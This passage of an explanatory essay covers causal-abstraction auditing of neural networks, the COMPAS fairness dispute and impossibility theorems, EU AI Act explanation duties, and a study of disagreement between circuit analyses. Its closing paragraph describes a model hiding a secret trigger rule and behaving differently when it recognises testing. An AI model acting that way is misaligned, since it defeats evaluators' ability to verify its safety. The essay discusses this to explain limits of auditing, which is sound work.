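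So an auditor could test the lender's network by fitting a map for "income" using only salaried applicants and then trying it on people who live on pensions or rental income. Success there would be better evidence than high accuracy on more salaried applicants. But the auditor would still have to choose which new cases to try, and a complex map might succeed on some of them for the wrong reasons.

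Geiger and colleagues also consider when part of a network represents something. The part must carry the information, the network must use that information, and the part must be able to get it wrong. The last condition conflicts with always choosing the algorithm that matches best. If the lender's network counts seasonal wages as zero income, an algorithm with a built-in exception for seasonal wages will match it perfectly. Only the algorithm without the exception, which matches slightly less well, lets the auditor say that the network misjudges these applicants' incomes.

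Their reply understates how easy false matches are to find. They write that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn the required maps, which is true for the algorithm that copies the first item. But the same kind of map matched the other two algorithms for the equality task almost perfectly and reached 100% on untrained language models.

### Restricting the map

The metric in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) does not by itself exclude contrived maps. The paper lists three measures that reduce the problem but do not eliminate it: assigning each variable a separate set of the system's parts, penalising maps that rely on an unstated assumption that a causal influence is absent, and intervening on several variables at once.

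The last of these would not rule out the maps in Sutter and colleagues' theorem, which also work for simultaneous swaps. Separate sets would help only if they consist of the network's actual neurons, because the theorem already gives each variable separate coordinates. But that requirement is strict. In earlier work on the equality task, researchers found no groups of neurons that matched the algorithm, but they found a match after a simple rotation of the activations.

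*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that an abstraction of a model carries over to any version of that model that only re-describes its variables one-to-one. Agreement after interventions therefore can't determine which description is natural. The analyst has to justify the choice of description on other grounds, such as how the network's later layers use the activations.

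### When the same interpretation means only the same behaviour

The freedom to choose a map also affects comparisons between networks. In an appendix to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva prove that such comparisons need a fixed level of abstraction, meaning a fixed set of variables for the interpretation. Without one, any two networks that give the same outputs on a task count as having the same interpretation.

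Suppose one lender's network compares debts with income, another's compares debts with collateral, and they make the same decision for every applicant. If the analyst may choose any level of abstraction, "the file goes in and the decision comes out" is a valid abstraction of both. Sun and Toneva also construct a larger network that runs the two side by side and averages their outputs. Each original network is an abstraction of this larger one, so having a common implementation does not show that two networks work alike. A third part of the theorem concerns networks with an unused component. Because a single real number can encode several others, one network's inner values fit inside the other's unused component.

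Fixing the level avoids the collapse, but the same network then has different interpretations at different levels. Two auditors who choose different variables can reach opposite conclusions about whether a lender's updated network still works as before, and both can be right. The choice of permitted maps also matters. If every map is allowed, all networks with the right outputs count as implementations of the same algorithm. At the other extreme, an analyst can use the full circuit as the interpretation and allow only one map. Then even a trivial change to the circuit's weights produces a different interpretation, so the lender's updated network would count as working differently.

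## The parallel in fairness: calibration against equal error rates

Auditors can also reach opposite conclusions from the same records without looking inside the model. This happened in a 2016 dispute about an algorithm used in US courts, which prompted the best-known impossibility theorems about AI. These theorems show that common measures of fairness conflict.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial tool that gives defendants a score from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how the news organisation obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and looked up who was arrested again within two years. It treated any score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending and calculated three measures for each group:

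- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people with no new arrest who had scored above 4.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with a new arrest who had scored 4 or less.
- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people scoring above 4 who had a new arrest.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
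| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased because, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a score above 4. The developer, Northpointe, later renamed Equivant, rejected this in its public *Response to ProPublica*, appealing to predictive parity, which requires the positive predictive value to be the same in both groups. Flores and colleagues also defended the tool in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They found that COMPAS was calibrated, meaning that people with the same score reoffended equally often whatever their group.

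ProPublica's own figures support both sides. The predictive values are close and the error rates are far apart.

### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that error rates like these must differ when predictive values are equal and the groups reoffend at different rates. The proof works by counting. Suppose a lender's model flags applicants as likely to default, and let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members who would default.

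1. In a group of N applicants, pN would default, and the model flags (1 − FNR)pN of them.
2. A share PPV of all flagged applicants would default, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one.
3. The number of wrong flags is therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)pN.
4. Dividing this by the (1 − p)N applicants who would repay gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

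If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, only the first factor differs, and it makes the false positive rates differ too. Here is an example with 1,000 applicants in each group, a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 300 |
| Would repay | 500 | 700 |
| Correct flags | 300 | 180 |
| Wrong flags | 200 | 120 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

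If the lender refuses everyone the model flags, applicants who would have repaid are more than twice as likely to be refused in group A.

The lender can choose which measure differs between the groups. To lower group A's false positive rate to 17% while keeping the same PPV, the model would have to miss 74% of that group's defaulters instead of 40%. If both groups had a false positive rate of 17% and a false negative rate of 40%, flagged applicants would have a 78% chance of default in group A and a 60% chance in group B.

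The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. The identity also allows a less familiar exception, where every flag is correct, though few lenders can be that certain about any borrower. In that case, the PPV is 1 and the false positive rate is zero in both groups, so the false negative rates can be equal too, even if the model misses most defaulters.

If COMPAS had had the same PPV and FNR for white defendants as for Black defendants, its false positive rate for white defendants would have been 27%, still far below the 45% for Black defendants. If it had instead had its overall error rates in both groups, about 67% of Black defendants with a score above 4 would have reoffended, compared with 56% of white defendants. A stricter cutoff doesn't equalize false positive rates either. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more as high risk, Black defendants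 were three times as likely as white defendants to be false positives.

### The theorem for scores

The identity applies to yes-or-no predictions at a particular cutoff. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem for the scores themselves. For a lender that gives each applicant a probability of default, their three conditions are:

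- **Calibration within groups:** in each group, a share v of the applicants with score v would default.
- **Balance for the positive class:** applicants who would default have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the negative class:** applicants who would repay have the same average score in both groups.

The three can hold together only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. A short argument with averages, much like one that Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, use, shows why. Let s₁ be the average score of defaulters and s₀ that of applicants who would repay, the same in both groups by the balance conditions. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so

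p × s₁ + (1 − p) × s₀ = p, and therefore (1 − p) × s₀ = p × (1 − s₁)

If s₁ is below 1, this gives p/(1 − p) = s₀/(1 − s₁). The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. If s₁ is 1, then s₀ must be 0, which is perfect prediction. For example, if the base rates are 50% in group A and 30% in group B, and defaulters in both groups score 0.7 on average, then applicants who would repay must average 0.3 in group A and about 0.13 in group B.

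The proof does not depend on how the scores were produced, so the theorem also covers loan officers who estimate risks by hand. According to Smola and Smola, researchers studying educational and employment tests had found conflicts of this kind in the 1960s and 1970s.

A third common measure, demographic parity, requires equal selection rates and conflicts with both of the others. Equal selection rates at every cutoff mean the groups have equal average scores, but calibration requires each group's average to match its base rate, and the base rates differ. Equal selection rates and equal error rates are possible together only if the score does not help predict who will default.

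### How much unfairness has to remain

The theorems establish that some unfairness must remain, but a regulator would want to know how much. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, give an exact answer for scores that are calibrated over the whole population, though not necessarily within each group:

miscalibration + imbalance = mean squared error × (A's share of defaulters − A's share of repayers)

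Miscalibration is a weighted sum of the differences between the two groups' default rates at each score. Imbalance is a weighted sum of the differences between the two groups' average scores among applicants with the same outcome. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the total unfairness budget.

We can apply this to the table above by giving each flagged applicant a score of 0.6 and each unflagged applicant a score of 0.27, the default rates of those two sets of people. The mean squared error is then 0.213. Group A contains 62.5% of the defaulters and 41.7% of the repayers, a difference of 0.208, so the budget is 0.213 × 0.208, or about 0.044. The gap in false positive rates accounts for only a quarter of it. The rest comes from the unflagged applicants, of whom 40% would default in group A and 17% in group B. Predictive parity concerns only flagged applicants, so a lender could report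 equal predictive values without mentioning this larger disparity.

Total unfairness shrinks as predictions become more accurate. In experiments on the COMPAS data, standard methods for reducing one kind of unfairness tended to increase another, and they also raised the total because they made predictions less accurate. However, a small total does not prove fair treatment, because its terms can be positive or negative, and unfairness against one group in one part of the population can cancel unfairness against the other group elsewhere.

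The conflict also depends on having only two possible outcomes. Elzayn and Goldin construct an exception that can be read as a lender predicting what fraction of a loan each borrower will repay. The fractions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the lender knows only whether a borrower will repay more than half. It predicts 0.75 for those who will and 0.25 for the others. Suppose group A contains 90% of the borrowers who will repay more than half and 10% of the others, and membership depends on nothing else. The predictions are then calibrated and balanced in both groups, although they are imperfect and group A repays more on average. Elzayn and Goldin also prove that the impossibility returns under extra conditions, including that group A's share rises or falls steadily with the outcome.

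### What small tolerances allow

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that satisfying all three fairness conditions, even approximately, requires approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction. That result describes the limit as the tolerance goes to zero. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) argues that practitioners rarely need exact equality, and that a tolerance of about 5 percentage points often leaves many solutions.

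They tested this on five data sources, including Ukrainian school exams and Taiwanese loans, with 32 combinations of an outcome and a characteristic such as sex or race. For each combination, they searched for a set of people to select that would nearly equalise the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the PPV. In 29 of the 32, such a set existed for at least some numbers of people selected. One of the three exceptions was the German exam, where the base rates were 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban ones.

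The search used the actual outcomes to choose the people, so it shows that suitable selections exist, but not that anyone could train a model to find them in advance. Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, address the practical problem by adjusting a model's outputs so that they violate three conflicting fairness measures only slightly. In their experiments, the adjustment improved fairness on these measures with little loss of performance.

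Bell and colleagues also give a formula for how many solutions exist when accuracy replaces the PPV, but accuracy, false positive rates and false negative rates can all be equal across groups even when base rates differ. A model that misjudges 30% of defaulters and 30% of repayers in both groups is 70% accurate in both, whatever the base rates.

A tolerance stated in percentage points can also allow a large relative disparity. Suppose the lender flags far fewer people, 185 in group A and 111 in group B, of whom 150 and 90 would default. The PPV is 81% and the FNR is 70% in both groups. The false positive rates are 7% and 3%, a difference within the 5-point tolerance. But applicants who would repay are 2.3 times as likely to be refused in group A as in group B, the same ratio as in the original example. Bell and colleagues found that solutions are more common when a model selects fewer people,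 probably in part because small rates can't differ by many points.

Other work avoids the impossibility by changing the problem. Reich and Vijaykumar, whose work Elzayn and Goldin cite, separate scoring from approval, so that the lender's scores are calibrated and the approvals based on them have equal error rates. This is possible only under certain conditions, and the approvals still lack predictive parity. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) considers people who change their behaviour in response to the rule, and proves that equal error rates and predictive parity can then both hold. Chouldechova's identity still applies because it is arithmetic, so except in its degenerate cases, such a rule must make the base rates equal.

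### Choosing a measure for a decision

If no rule satisfies every measure, somebody has to decide which measure matters most for the decision at hand. Chouldechova considers a policy under which a high score leads to a harsher penalty. The average extra penalty for one group is the difference between the high-score and low-score penalties, multiplied by the difference between the groups' chances of a high score. If a score above 4 meant ten more days in jail, Black defendants who would not reoffend would spend about two more days there on average than white defendants who would not. Those Black defendants have good reason to object to unequal false positive rates, and the score's calibration does not answer their objection.

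When a high score brings help instead, such as tutoring for pupils at risk of failing, the false negative rate matters more, because it measures the share of people needing help who don't get it. The argument for calibration is that if the same score means different risks in the two groups, a decision-maker who wants accurate predictions has an incentive to treat people differently by group. Chouldechova regards equal selection rates as well suited to hiring or admissions, but hard to justify for predictions of reoffending.

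*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) goes further, arguing that the standard measures rest on different moral values and that all of them may be inappropriate in a given case. For instance, they count every refusal as equally bad, although a refused loan may leave one applicant without a holiday and another without a home.

Smola and Smola prove that no finite list of criteria can certify fairness. Their criteria compare the two groups' averages of some function of people's features. If the groups' data differ in any way, then for every finite list of such criteria that a model satisfies, there is another that it violates, even when base rates are equal. But the violated criterion need not concern anything unfair. The theorem would still apply if the groups differed only in the length of their street names. It rules out certifying that groups are identical in every respect,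 which is more than most people mean by fair treatment.

### How institutions handled the conflict

One response is to set a single measure for a particular use. Under the US four-fifths rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact in employment. If the 1,000 applicants in each group above had been seeking jobs and the employer had rejected everyone with a flag, the selection rates would be 50% and 70%, a ratio of 71%, and the employer would fail the test. With the stricter flags, the rates would be 81.5% and 88.9%, a ratio of 92%, and the employer would pass despite the unequal false positive rates.

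The rule needs only a count of who applied and who was selected, so it can be checked before outcomes are known. It is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal bodies adopted in 1978. An employer that falls short can still show that its procedure is job-related, and the Guidelines set out how. In *Title VII and AI* (2023), the EEOC, which enforces federal employment discrimination law, discussed how the law on adverse impact may apply to AI hiring tools. The ratio has also spread to fairness research generally, as *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) notes. That paper warns that studies reporting a single measure can hide the trade-off that practitioners most need to see.

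Fixing a measure settled the mathematical conflict, but the legal dispute continued. In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US government on the law, concluded that the Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. The Justice Department said that the Guidelines had pressured employers to discriminate by race, since employers could be liable for unequal results whatever their intent. The federal personnel office removed references to the Guidelines from its own regulations on 31 July, as the law firm NT Lakis reports in *OPM removes uniform guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected that a final rule rescinding its interpretive parts of the Guidelines would be issued in November 2026 and take effect in January 2027. The Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines*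 (2026) advises employers that liability for disparate impact would remain even without the Guidelines.

New York City's Local Law 144 uses the same ratio but sets no pass mark. Employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor calculate the ratio by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of these, and must publish a summary. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits for only 18. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so a missing audit does not necessarily mean that an employer broke the law.

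Standards bodies have mostly left the choice of measure to the user. ISO/IEC TR 24027 describes several measures, including demographic parity and equal error rates, but as a technical report it contains no requirements. NIST SP 1270, from the US standards institute, is voluntary guidance. It divides bias into systemic, human and statistical kinds and warns against attending only to statistical bias. IEEE 7003-2024 is a full standard, though also voluntary. It asks organisations to keep a "bias profile" that records how they considered bias over a system's life. An outsider could see from this record why a lender preferred one measure to another, but two lenders with the same data could still justify opposite choices.

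### Where the comparison with explanations holds

The theorem on feature rankings is the closest counterpart to the fairness result among explanation criteria. Both results prove an exact contradiction under a checkable condition, which is unequal base rates for fairness and the Rashomon property for rankings. The conflict between recourse and robustness is similar, since it disappears when the set of approved files has a simple enough shape.

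But many of the results about explanations don't show that criteria contradict each other. SHAP can satisfy its axioms and still mislead an applicant, and many circuits can pass the same test. The closest fairness result is Smola and Smola's theorem, in which a model satisfies every item on a list but the list leaves something unchecked.

Fairness and interpretability also differ in how much a measurement depends on the analyst. Anyone with ProPublica's table can recalculate every rate in it and get the same answer, without a baseline, an alignment map or any knowledge of how COMPAS works. This is also why counting decisions and outcomes is a better check for discrimination than a SHAP ranking, which can change when the lender retrains its model. Two competent analysts can disagree about how an interpretation of a network scores, because the score depends on choices such as when two internal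 values count as equal.

Fairness measures have such problems too. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had kept some reoffenders whom it should have excluded because their scores were too recent. Correcting this lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2% and changes the predictive values, but has little effect on the error rates at the centre of the dispute. A new arrest is also an imperfect record of a new crime, particularly if the police watch one group more closely. A lender has a worse problem because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it cannot directly count its false positives.

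Adjusting the data can also hide these problems. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites a 2026 study by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data until the groups had equal base rates. The usual measures then indicated parity, but data from audit studies, which typically send employers matched applications, still showed a disparity of about 10%. Better records can correct these factual errors, but for most explanations of a trained network, no such record exists.

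Better predictions also have opposite effects in fairness and explanation. In Elzayn and Goldin's identity, greater accuracy reduces the unavoidable unfairness. In Suzuki and Wang's inequality, the closest counterpart for explanations, a model that gives the right answer a higher probability may need a longer explanation. The identity is also more useful in practice, because a regulator with outcome data can estimate every term in it, whereas the inequality contains a Kolmogorov complexity, which is uncomputable.

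## What auditors must certify and how far their findings differ

Most trained networks have no record of the correct explanation for them, yet EU law will require companies to explain some of these networks. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, places extra duties on companies whose systems it classes as high-risk. The listed uses include credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act calls the company that develops a system its provider and the company that uses it its deployer, so a lender that builds its own credit model is both.

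### What the AI Act requires, and for whom

The Act's four main provisions on explanation (Article 13, Article 14, Annex IV and Article 86) require different things for different readers. The European Commission's online edition of the Act gives their wording.

| Provision | Who must supply it | Who receives it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | A system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret and use its output appropriately |
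| Article 14(4)(c) | Provider | The person who oversees the system in use | The ability to interpret the output correctly, given the tools available |
| Annex IV, points 2(b) and 2(e) | Provider | National authorities and notified bodies | The general logic of the system, and an assessment of the measures that help deployers interpret its outputs |
| Article 86(1) | Deployer | A person whom a decision significantly affects | A clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

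Annex IV lists the contents of the technical documentation but not its readers. Article 11 names them in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They include notified bodies, the organisations that EU countries approve to assess systems before they go on the market.

An explanation that suits one of these readers may be useless to another. The loan officer who oversees the model needs to know when to distrust its output. An authority needs to judge whether the system complies with the Act. A refused applicant may want to contest the refusal, and the consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must make this possible. "With an income of 34 you would have been approved" could help the applicant but reveals little about the system's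 general logic, while a circuit reveals more of that logic but gives the applicant little help.

None of the four provisions sets a measure of correctness or mentions circuits. Point 2(b) lists the general logic among the design specifications, along with the main design choices and what the system is meant to optimise. A lender could plausibly comply by describing the type of model, its inputs and its training objective, without examining any activations.

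No outside auditor has to certify the explanation for a credit model either. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, biometric systems are currently the only systems on the list of high-risk uses that a notified body may have to assess. The lender assesses its own model and keeps the documentation for ten years in case an authority requests it.

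The amendment also postponed the providers' duties, which were due to start on 2 August 2026, because standards and national authorities weren't ready. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, including credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. A lender that deploys a model in November 2027 and never redesigns it could therefore avoid these duties for that model. It is unclear whether retraining on new data would count as a redesign.

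The start date of the applicant's right under Article 86 is less certain. The amendment did not postpone the chapter that contains it, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* still gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date. On that reading, the right already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a lender could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk until December 2027.

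### One network, thousands of analyses

A provider that wanted to go further than a general description could file a circuit, but the filing would be of little use if a second competent analyst with the same software would have filed an incompatible one. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how often this happens for GPT-2 small on the "John and Mary" task. The study used multiverse analysis, a method from psychology in which the researcher analyses the data using every combination of reasonable choices and reports how much the results vary.

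Mahale varied seven choices, and took every option from a published implementation:

- the quantity that the search uses to score connections (seven options)
- what replaces the activations outside the circuit (seven options)
- how to corrupt the prompts that supply replacement activations (four options, which matter for only five of the seven replacement methods)
- the metric for judging a circuit (four options)
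- the threshold that determines how large a circuit to keep (three options)
- the wording of the prompts (two options)
- the random seed, which determines the sample of prompts (five options)

The replacement and corruption methods give 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 combinations, so there are 7 × 22 × 2 × 5 = 1,540 searches. Judging each with four metrics and three thresholds makes 18,480 analyses. One of the seven search options crashed every time because of an error in the software library. Mahale did not fix it because the library was part of what the study was testing, so 15,840 analyses remained. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of these, and the other 7,561 each produced a circuit.

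A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement of the kind a provider might file. The main version, for an overseer, gives the circuit's main location (early, middle or late layers) and its size (sparse, moderate or distributed). A simpler version gives only the layers, and a more detailed one adds the part of the prompt that matters most. The version for an affected person starts with that part of the prompt. Mahale didn't use a language model to write the statements, because variation in the model's output would have been impossible to separate from variation in the circuits.

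### Measuring disagreement between statements

The flip rate is the chance that two different analyses, drawn at random, lead to different statements. If N is the number of analyses and n_c the number that lead to statement c, then

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

where the sum runs over all the statements. Suppose ten auditors examine the lender's network. Six conclude that it makes its decision in the early layers, three say the late layers and one says the middle. The ten auditors form 45 pairs. The six who chose the early layers make 15 agreeing pairs and the three who chose the late layers make 3, so 27 pairs disagree and the flip rate is 60%.

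Mahale also proposes a test of whether evidence is fit to file. Evidence passes if at least a fraction 1 − α of the analyses reach the same statement, where α is the tolerance. With α = 20%, the ten auditors fail, because only 60% of them chose the most common statement. If eight had said "early" and two "late", they would have passed, but 16 of the 45 pairs of auditors, or 36%, would still disagree. Evidence can therefore pass even when two auditors have a good chance of contradicting each other.

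For GPT-2 small, the flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement, which described a distributed circuit in the early layers, reached 41.1%, far below the 80% needed at the loosest tolerance Mahale considered. The second most common, at 28.5%, described a sparse circuit in the late layers. Even the simplest statement for an affected person, which had only two versions, differed in 39.5% of pairs, and the more common version reached 72.9%.

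Making all the analysts use the same option for one choice helped only a little:

| Choice that is the same for everyone | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Replacement activations | 70.1% |
| Search objective | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Corruption of prompts | 70.9% |
| Wording of prompts | 72.3% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |

The choices that most change the circuit differ from those that most change the statement. The combination of replacement and corruption methods accounts for 79% of the variation in log circuit size, while the metric accounts for less than 1%. Mahale concludes that a standards body that looked only at the circuits would standardise the wrong choice. However, the table covers one choice at a time. Fixing the replacement and corruption methods together might reduce the flip rate much more, because differences in circuit size cause most of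 the disagreement.

### The effect of circuit size

The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, out of 32,491 in the network. A third had 10 and more than a quarter had 10,000. This range explains why the median pair of circuits in the study shared only 4% of their combined connections. If a 10-connection circuit lies entirely inside one with 10,000, their overlap is only 0.1%. Given the sizes Mahale reports, the median would be just 5% even if every smaller circuit lay entirely inside every larger one.

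The median is therefore almost no evidence that the circuits conflict. The pairs of equal size, about a fifth of the total, are better evidence. If the circuits were nested in this way, the two circuits in each of these pairs would be identical. But only 1% of all pairs had an overlap above 80%, so the circuits in most pairs of equal size must differ substantially.

Circuit size also affects the statements directly, because the main version includes it. The two most common statements are partly compatible, since a large circuit that lies mostly in the early layers could include a few important connections in the late ones. Mahale therefore removed size from the statement, which reduced the flip rate to 57.3%. Also restricting the comparison to circuits of equal size reduced it to 27.1%, still above the 20% threshold that Mahale had set in advance for a serious problem.

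The 27.1% is an average over very different cases. When size is left in the statement, the flip rate between circuits of equal size is almost the same, 27.5%, and Mahale breaks this figure down by circuit size. Circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections all led to the same statement, but at each smaller size, between 34% and 58% of pairs disagreed.

The unanimity among large circuits is weak evidence of how GPT-2 performs the task. A circuit with 10,000 connections contains nearly a third of the network, and even random circuits of 1,000 or more connections touch every component and lead to the same statement. The counts imply that these very large circuits make up 2,692 of the 3,107 that lead to the most common statement, and therefore much of the agreement that Mahale found.

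The comparison with random circuits also depends on circuit size. Across all sizes, statements from random circuits differed less often than those from real ones (67.7% of pairs compared with 73.2%), because the large random circuits always agree. At equal size, statements from random circuits differed more often (42.3% compared with 27.5%). Circuit discovery therefore finds something about the network, but not consistently enough to pass Mahale's filing test.

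### Whether the circuits do the same thing

An obvious objection is that circuits can look different and still carry out the same computation, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found for the copying task. If so, the flip rate measures only which of several equivalent circuits an analyst happened to find. Mahale tested this by running pairs of circuits on the same prompts and checking whether they got the same ones right. They agreed on 60.3% of prompts. But two circuits with no connection would also agree fairly often, simply because each is right part of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

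κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. Here it was 0.015, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 59.7% of prompts. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. The smallest circuits, a third of those in the study, chose the right name 51% of the time, no better than chance, so they could not do the task on their own. Two circuits that both perform at chance will agree only by chance, whatever they have in common. Some of the smallest circuits probably qualified because of the comprehensiveness metric, which normally gives a circuit a high score if removing it damages the model's performance, even if the circuit is not sufficient for the task.

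The largest circuits were right about 95% of the time and agreed on 92% of prompts, but kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size, so they rarely failed on the same prompts and aren't copies of one another. But this is weak evidence about whether they succeed in the same way on the other prompts, which Bayat Makou and colleagues tested more directly.

Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words in the prompts and kept the method of analysis, whereas Mahale mostly changed the method. Both studies could be right if repeated searches with one method find versions of the same computation, but different methods find different parts of the network. Either way, an authority that received two incompatible documents couldn't tell from them whether they described the same computation.

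Mahale also predicted that statements would differ more than the circuits' behaviour. This held when all the circuits were pooled: 73.2% of pairs of statements differed, while the circuits' results differed on only 39.7% of prompts. But at six of the ten sizes, the gap was smaller than the 10 points Mahale required, and at five of those the circuits' results differed more than the statements. Mahale reports both results and warns that pooling objects of different sizes can reverse a conclusion.

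### How far the 73% figure applies

The study has one author and covers one small, early language model and one task. Mahale fixed the thresholds and decision rules before running the main analyses, which makes it unlikely that the result comes from selective reporting. A repeat on Pythia-160m is planned, and the criteria for success are already public. It is unknown whether larger models would give a higher or lower flip rate.

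The 73.2% also doesn't measure the chance that two real auditors would disagree. Mahale gives every combination of choices the same weight, but real auditors would often follow a tutorial or the software's default settings, and would probably agree more. Discarding some analyses then makes the weights unequal. For the comprehensiveness metric, 13 of 3,960 analyses were discarded, compared with 78% for the sufficiency metric, so comprehensiveness accounts for 52% of the remaining analyses instead of the intended 25%.

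The library lacks some defensible methods, and adding them would lower the flip rate if they mostly led to the most common statement. Mahale is therefore wrong to infer from their absence that the flip rate is a lower bound for the field as a whole.

The rule that turns circuits into statements is the part of the study most open to doubt, as Mahale accepts. Changing the boundaries between the size categories made little difference, with flip rates between 70% and 77%. But the statements mainly describe where a circuit is and how large it is, not what it does. A statement such as "The model suppresses the name that occurs twice" would be closer to the "general logic" that Annex IV requires, and analysts whose circuits lie in different layers might all agree on it. Or they might disagree more, since describing a function takes more interpretation than counting connections. Mahale's study can't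 settle this, because its program reads only a circuit's location, size and inputs, and so can't produce such a statement.

### Two peer-reviewed accounts of one computation

Researchers have disagreed about what a network does as well as where it does it. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute over small networks trained on group operations. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two. One example is the ways of shuffling five cards, where doing one shuffle after another is itself a shuffle. Another is addition modulo 113, the task in one of Palumbo and colleagues' experiments.

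Chughtai and colleagues published an explanation of such networks in 2023, based on representations, which are matrices that multiply the way the group's elements combine. Stander and colleagues published a competing explanation in 2024, based on cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides a larger one. Both papers passed peer review. In 2025, Wu and colleagues combined the two accounts in a single framework. According to Lan and colleagues, this showed that each account was partly correct, but that differences in experimental method had made them impossible to compare.

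Conditions favoured agreement, since the networks were tiny, the mathematics of groups is well understood, and the researchers had no reason to favour one answer. Even so, reconciling the explanations took about two years and a third paper. An auditor in 2024 would have found two credible accounts in the literature and no accepted way to choose between them. But the outcome is more encouraging than Mahale's figures, because the disagreement led to a better explanation. Counting the two papers as one disagreeing pair would miss that both had found part of the answer.

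Lan and colleagues want the field to develop auditing guidelines, starting with an online platform where researchers would collect replications, criticisms and negative results that don't fit into papers. As early examples of what the guidelines could contain, they suggest that analysts who swap activations should try several ways of corrupting the prompts and report how much the outcome changes. Analysts should also run their method on random models to check that the result gets worse, test explanations on random samples of data rather than hand-picked cases, and report failures. Following this advice would have exposed several of the problems in Mahale's study, such as statements that come out the same for large random circuits.

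They do not yet propose to certify anything. They think nobody should trust an auditing system until people have tested and refined it in practice, and that a study could meet every guideline and still be wrong.

### Evidence that outside evaluators cannot get

The analysts discussed so far could all inspect the network, copy its activations and run it as often as necessary, but outside evaluators often can't. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that AI laws and guidelines presume evidence that independent evaluators cannot obtain with the access they have. The paper calls this mismatch the audit gap.

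The five levels of access, from lowest to highest, are observing a model's behaviour, reading its documentation, having partial access to its internals, having full access, and working inside a state body. Each law or guideline is rated by comparing the level that its accepted evidence requires with the level that evaluators such as the UK AI Security Institute and METR routinely get under voluntary agreements. Green means the evaluators' access is sufficient, amber means better access arrangements could close the gap, and red means the necessary access isn't in use at scale.

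The paper covers 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, and discusses seven in detail. None of the seven is rated green throughout. The EU entry is amber, but it concerns Article 55 of the AI Act, which covers the most capable general-purpose models, not credit models. California's SB-53, a law on advanced AI models, is red. Both entries list the same kinds of evidence, behaviour and documentation, so the difference in colour must come from a judgement about what it would take to verify each law's claims. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that the ratings involve such judgements, and say that the overall result holds under plausible changes to the disputed ones.

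Their argument doesn't depend on the colours. Tests can show that a model has some property, but they can't show that a hidden one is absent, because a model that conceals it during testing produces the same results as a model that never had it. Suppose the lender's network contained a secret rule to approve anyone who asks for exactly 7,777 euros. An auditor who tried 300 randomly chosen files would almost certainly miss it. Hidden properties are even harder to find if a model can recognise when someone is testing it.

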